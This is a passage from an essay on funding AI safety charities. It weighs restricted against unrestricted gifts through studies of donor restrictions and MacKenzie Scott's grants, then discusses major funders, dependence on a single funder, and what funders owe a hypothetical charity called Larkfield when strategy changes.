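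A few very large gifts account for much of the gap. When Eckel and colleagues capped the top 5 percent of gifts, the gap shrank from $82 to $35, though it remained statistically significant. A test of the whole distribution of gifts, rather than the averages, gave weaker evidence of a difference.

Larkfield could easily copy this by putting a box marked "research only" on its donation page. It would learn what donors wanted instead of guessing, and the experiment suggests it might lose little freedom. But a graduate choosing between a university and one of its colleges probably has little at stake, since either gift supports the same institution. An AI safety donor may think one option prevents a catastrophe and the other brings it closer, so many more donors might tick the box. The experiment also measured only what people gave, not what the university achieved with the money.

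Yermack's *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent US Art Museums* found that museums with strong donor restrictions spent relatively less on administration and more on programs. Restricted gifts also appeared to make the museums more stable, but left their managers with less flexibility. This supports using restrictions to control managers, though it doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the difference. Donors choose which museums to trust with unrestricted money, and museums that attract restricted gifts may already differ from the others.

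The result doesn't apply well to Larkfield. A museum that spends more on exhibitions and less on its offices is probably doing what its donors want, and its paintings remain worth showing when a forecast changes. Larkfield's directors and donors disagree about which program to run, and nobody accuses it of spending too much on administration. A restriction that protected the wrong program would make Larkfield's accounts look better while it achieved less.

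The best evidence about large unrestricted gifts comes from MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations with no limits on how or when they spend it. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, surveyed recipients in 2024, and 813 of them, or 43 percent, responded. Their median gift was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the previous year's budget. The study also compared the tax filings of about a thousand recipients with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, causes and sources of revenue but no gift from Scott.

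Most recipients did not spend the money quickly, although critics of such gifts expect them to spend too fast and then collapse. Even those that received their gifts in 2020 had spent a median of 60 percent by the time of the survey. Two years after the gift, recipients' expenses had grown by nearly 50 percent, against about 25 percent for the comparison group, and their cash reserves covered twice as many months. Of the leaders surveyed, 81 percent reported no challenges connected with the gift and 2 percent reported a major one, but about a quarter expected at least some difficulty covering continuing costs once the money was gone.

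These results have several limitations. Leaders have little reason to complain about a donor who might give again. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues could not check whether leaders whose organizations had problems were less likely to reply. Scott selected organizations with stable finances and good records, and the matching can't fully account for those qualities. The researchers surveyed recipients only one to four years after their gifts. Their center had received $10 million from Scott, although other funders paid for the study.

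Nearly a third of the organizations that replied do advocacy and 8 percent do research, so some resemble AI safety groups. But growth and healthy reserves don't show whether an organization kept to a good plan, and reserves can make drift easier. Scott's gifts were also smaller relative to their recipients than gifts in AI safety. The two cryptocurrency gifts MIRI received in 2021 were worth about three years of its spending, and Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was far larger.

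None of these studies randomly assigned charities to receive restricted or unrestricted money and then measured which group did more good. Donors who say restrictions prevent harmful drift and charities that say freedom produces better decisions are both relying mostly on argument.

### What AI safety funders do now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, describes an approach close to short, renewable grants. The funder usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider renewing the grant, perhaps for a larger amount. It could also add money early if a project was clearly succeeding.

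Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for unrestricted grants than for project grants. It expected an organization seeking general support to have plans that closely matched its past successes, and advised those whose plans had changed a lot to apply for a project grant. For Larkfield, with six years of research behind it and a new policy office, that would probably mean a project grant. The rule makes sense for the funder, since research and advocacy require different skills, but it gives a charity less freedom when it is trying something new.

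Money also reaches small projects through regranting, in which donors pool their money and fund managers choose the recipients. From 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants this way, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 on average. It is now closing, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* will make somewhat larger grants, mainly for early-stage work, including new projects at existing organizations.

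| Funder | Usual grant | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance call | $200,000 to $2 million a year at first | One or two years, with possible renewal |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000, rarely over $300,000 | Always open to applications |
| Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* | $100,000 to $2 million | About $10 million in total, with applications due by October 23, 2026 |

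The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and others, has also used matching, for example in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. A match gives small donors some influence over a large funder's money. If they dislike a new strategy and stop giving, the charity loses both their gifts and the matching funds. A charity could also lose money this way after a change that was right but unpopular.

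### Dependence on one funder

A charity can be locked into a plan even without restrictions on its funding. If Larkfield relied on one funder as heavily as MIRI relied on Open Philanthropy in 2020, its directors would have to consider what the funder wanted before considering a change of plan. They might keep a failing laboratory open because the funder liked it, or close a good one because the funder had become interested in policy. The second case would be mission drift caused by a donor.

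Grantees can feel pressure to agree with a funder even if it never threatens them, because they can guess what it prefers from the grants it makes and the people it hires. A funder that says it welcomes disagreement may mean it, but a director with 30 salaries to pay has good reason not to test that.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). While it lasts, a large grant can make an organization more independent by freeing staff from constant fundraising. The danger comes near the end of the grant, if no other funder is big enough to replace the original one. The team that Larkfield moved to policy and communication would cost $5.4 million a year, more than half of what Astralis planned to spend in its whole call, while one of EA Funds' larger grants would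 pay for a single employee.

Having several funders helps less if they all take advice from the same people. Coefficient Giving recommends grants to more than 20 philanthropists besides its main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers. Coefficient Giving had reason to emphasize the shortage, since it was trying to attract applicants. But if the post is broadly right, a charity could lose several funders at once because of one adviser's doubts about its new strategy. The shortage also makes consent clauses riskier, because a request to change a grant may have to wait behind many new applications.

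Several funders may also lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like donors who work at the leading AI companies, have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asks what would happen if those companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. That could hurt a charity in the middle of a three-year research project, even if it mattered less to the cause as a whole. One commenter on his draft thought the loss might not matter so much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled.

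Larkfield can reduce its dependence by keeping a year's spending in reserve and capping any one funder's share at, say, a third of its budget. But reserves tie up money that could do good now, and they weaken the check that yearly donors have on the directors. A cap could mean turning down a good grant only because of its size. A dominant funder can help by giving unrestricted support for long enough to cover a change of plan, and by promising in writing not to withdraw a current grant because the grantee reports that its research has failed.

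### When the funder changes its mind

Funders change strategy too, and the arguments about what Larkfield owes its donors also apply to what they owe Larkfield. A foundation that has promised three payments should make them unless the agreement lets it stop. If it only encouraged Larkfield to expect a renewal, it hasn't promised one, but Larkfield may have hired people because of that encouragement. In that case, the foundation should warn Larkfield early enough for it to find other money or close the work properly.

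Coefficient Giving had meant to keep its AI governance call open indefinitely, but closed it so that its staff could spend less time on applications and more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. It explained this publicly and expected its total giving on AI governance to grow in 2026. Someone who had planned to apply could be disappointed but had no right to a grant. If Coefficient Giving had urged an organization to build a new team and then apply, that organization would have a stronger complaint.

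The end of the Long-Term Future Fund affects donors as well as grantees. The new fund has a different team, and its scope only partly overlaps with the old one's. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* presents it as a distinct fund, partly because people associated the old one so closely with the individuals who ran it. This is fairer to donors than keeping the old name, because monthly donors can see that they are being asked to trust different people.

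A foundation that ends a long relationship with a charity should give it notice and a final grant. If a foundation had paid 60 percent of Larkfield's $8 million budget for six years, its departure would remove $4.8 million a year. A year's notice and a final grant of half the usual size would give Larkfield about 18 months to replace the money or reduce its staff. The final grant should be unrestricted, because the charity may need to spend it on redundancy pay, fundraising or a merger instead of the original project. The foundation owes much less if it leaves because of the charity's misconduct.

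Funders can object that these duties would lock them in too. Money spent on a slow exit can't go to work they now consider better, and if every grant created a claim to the next one, they would make fewer and smaller first grants. These are good reasons to limit the duties to what the funder led people to expect, and to be clear about renewal at the start.

A funder can commit money years ahead, as Coefficient Giving has done in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that it and Good Ventures would provide $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. The money follows GiveWell's recommendations, so most individual charities aren't guaranteed any, although $2 billion is for malaria. A long commitment is easier in global health because the evidence about what works is far better than in AI safety. But an AI safety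 funder could still promise a total for several years to reducing AI risk, and let a group of reviewers move the money between research and advocacy as the evidence changed.
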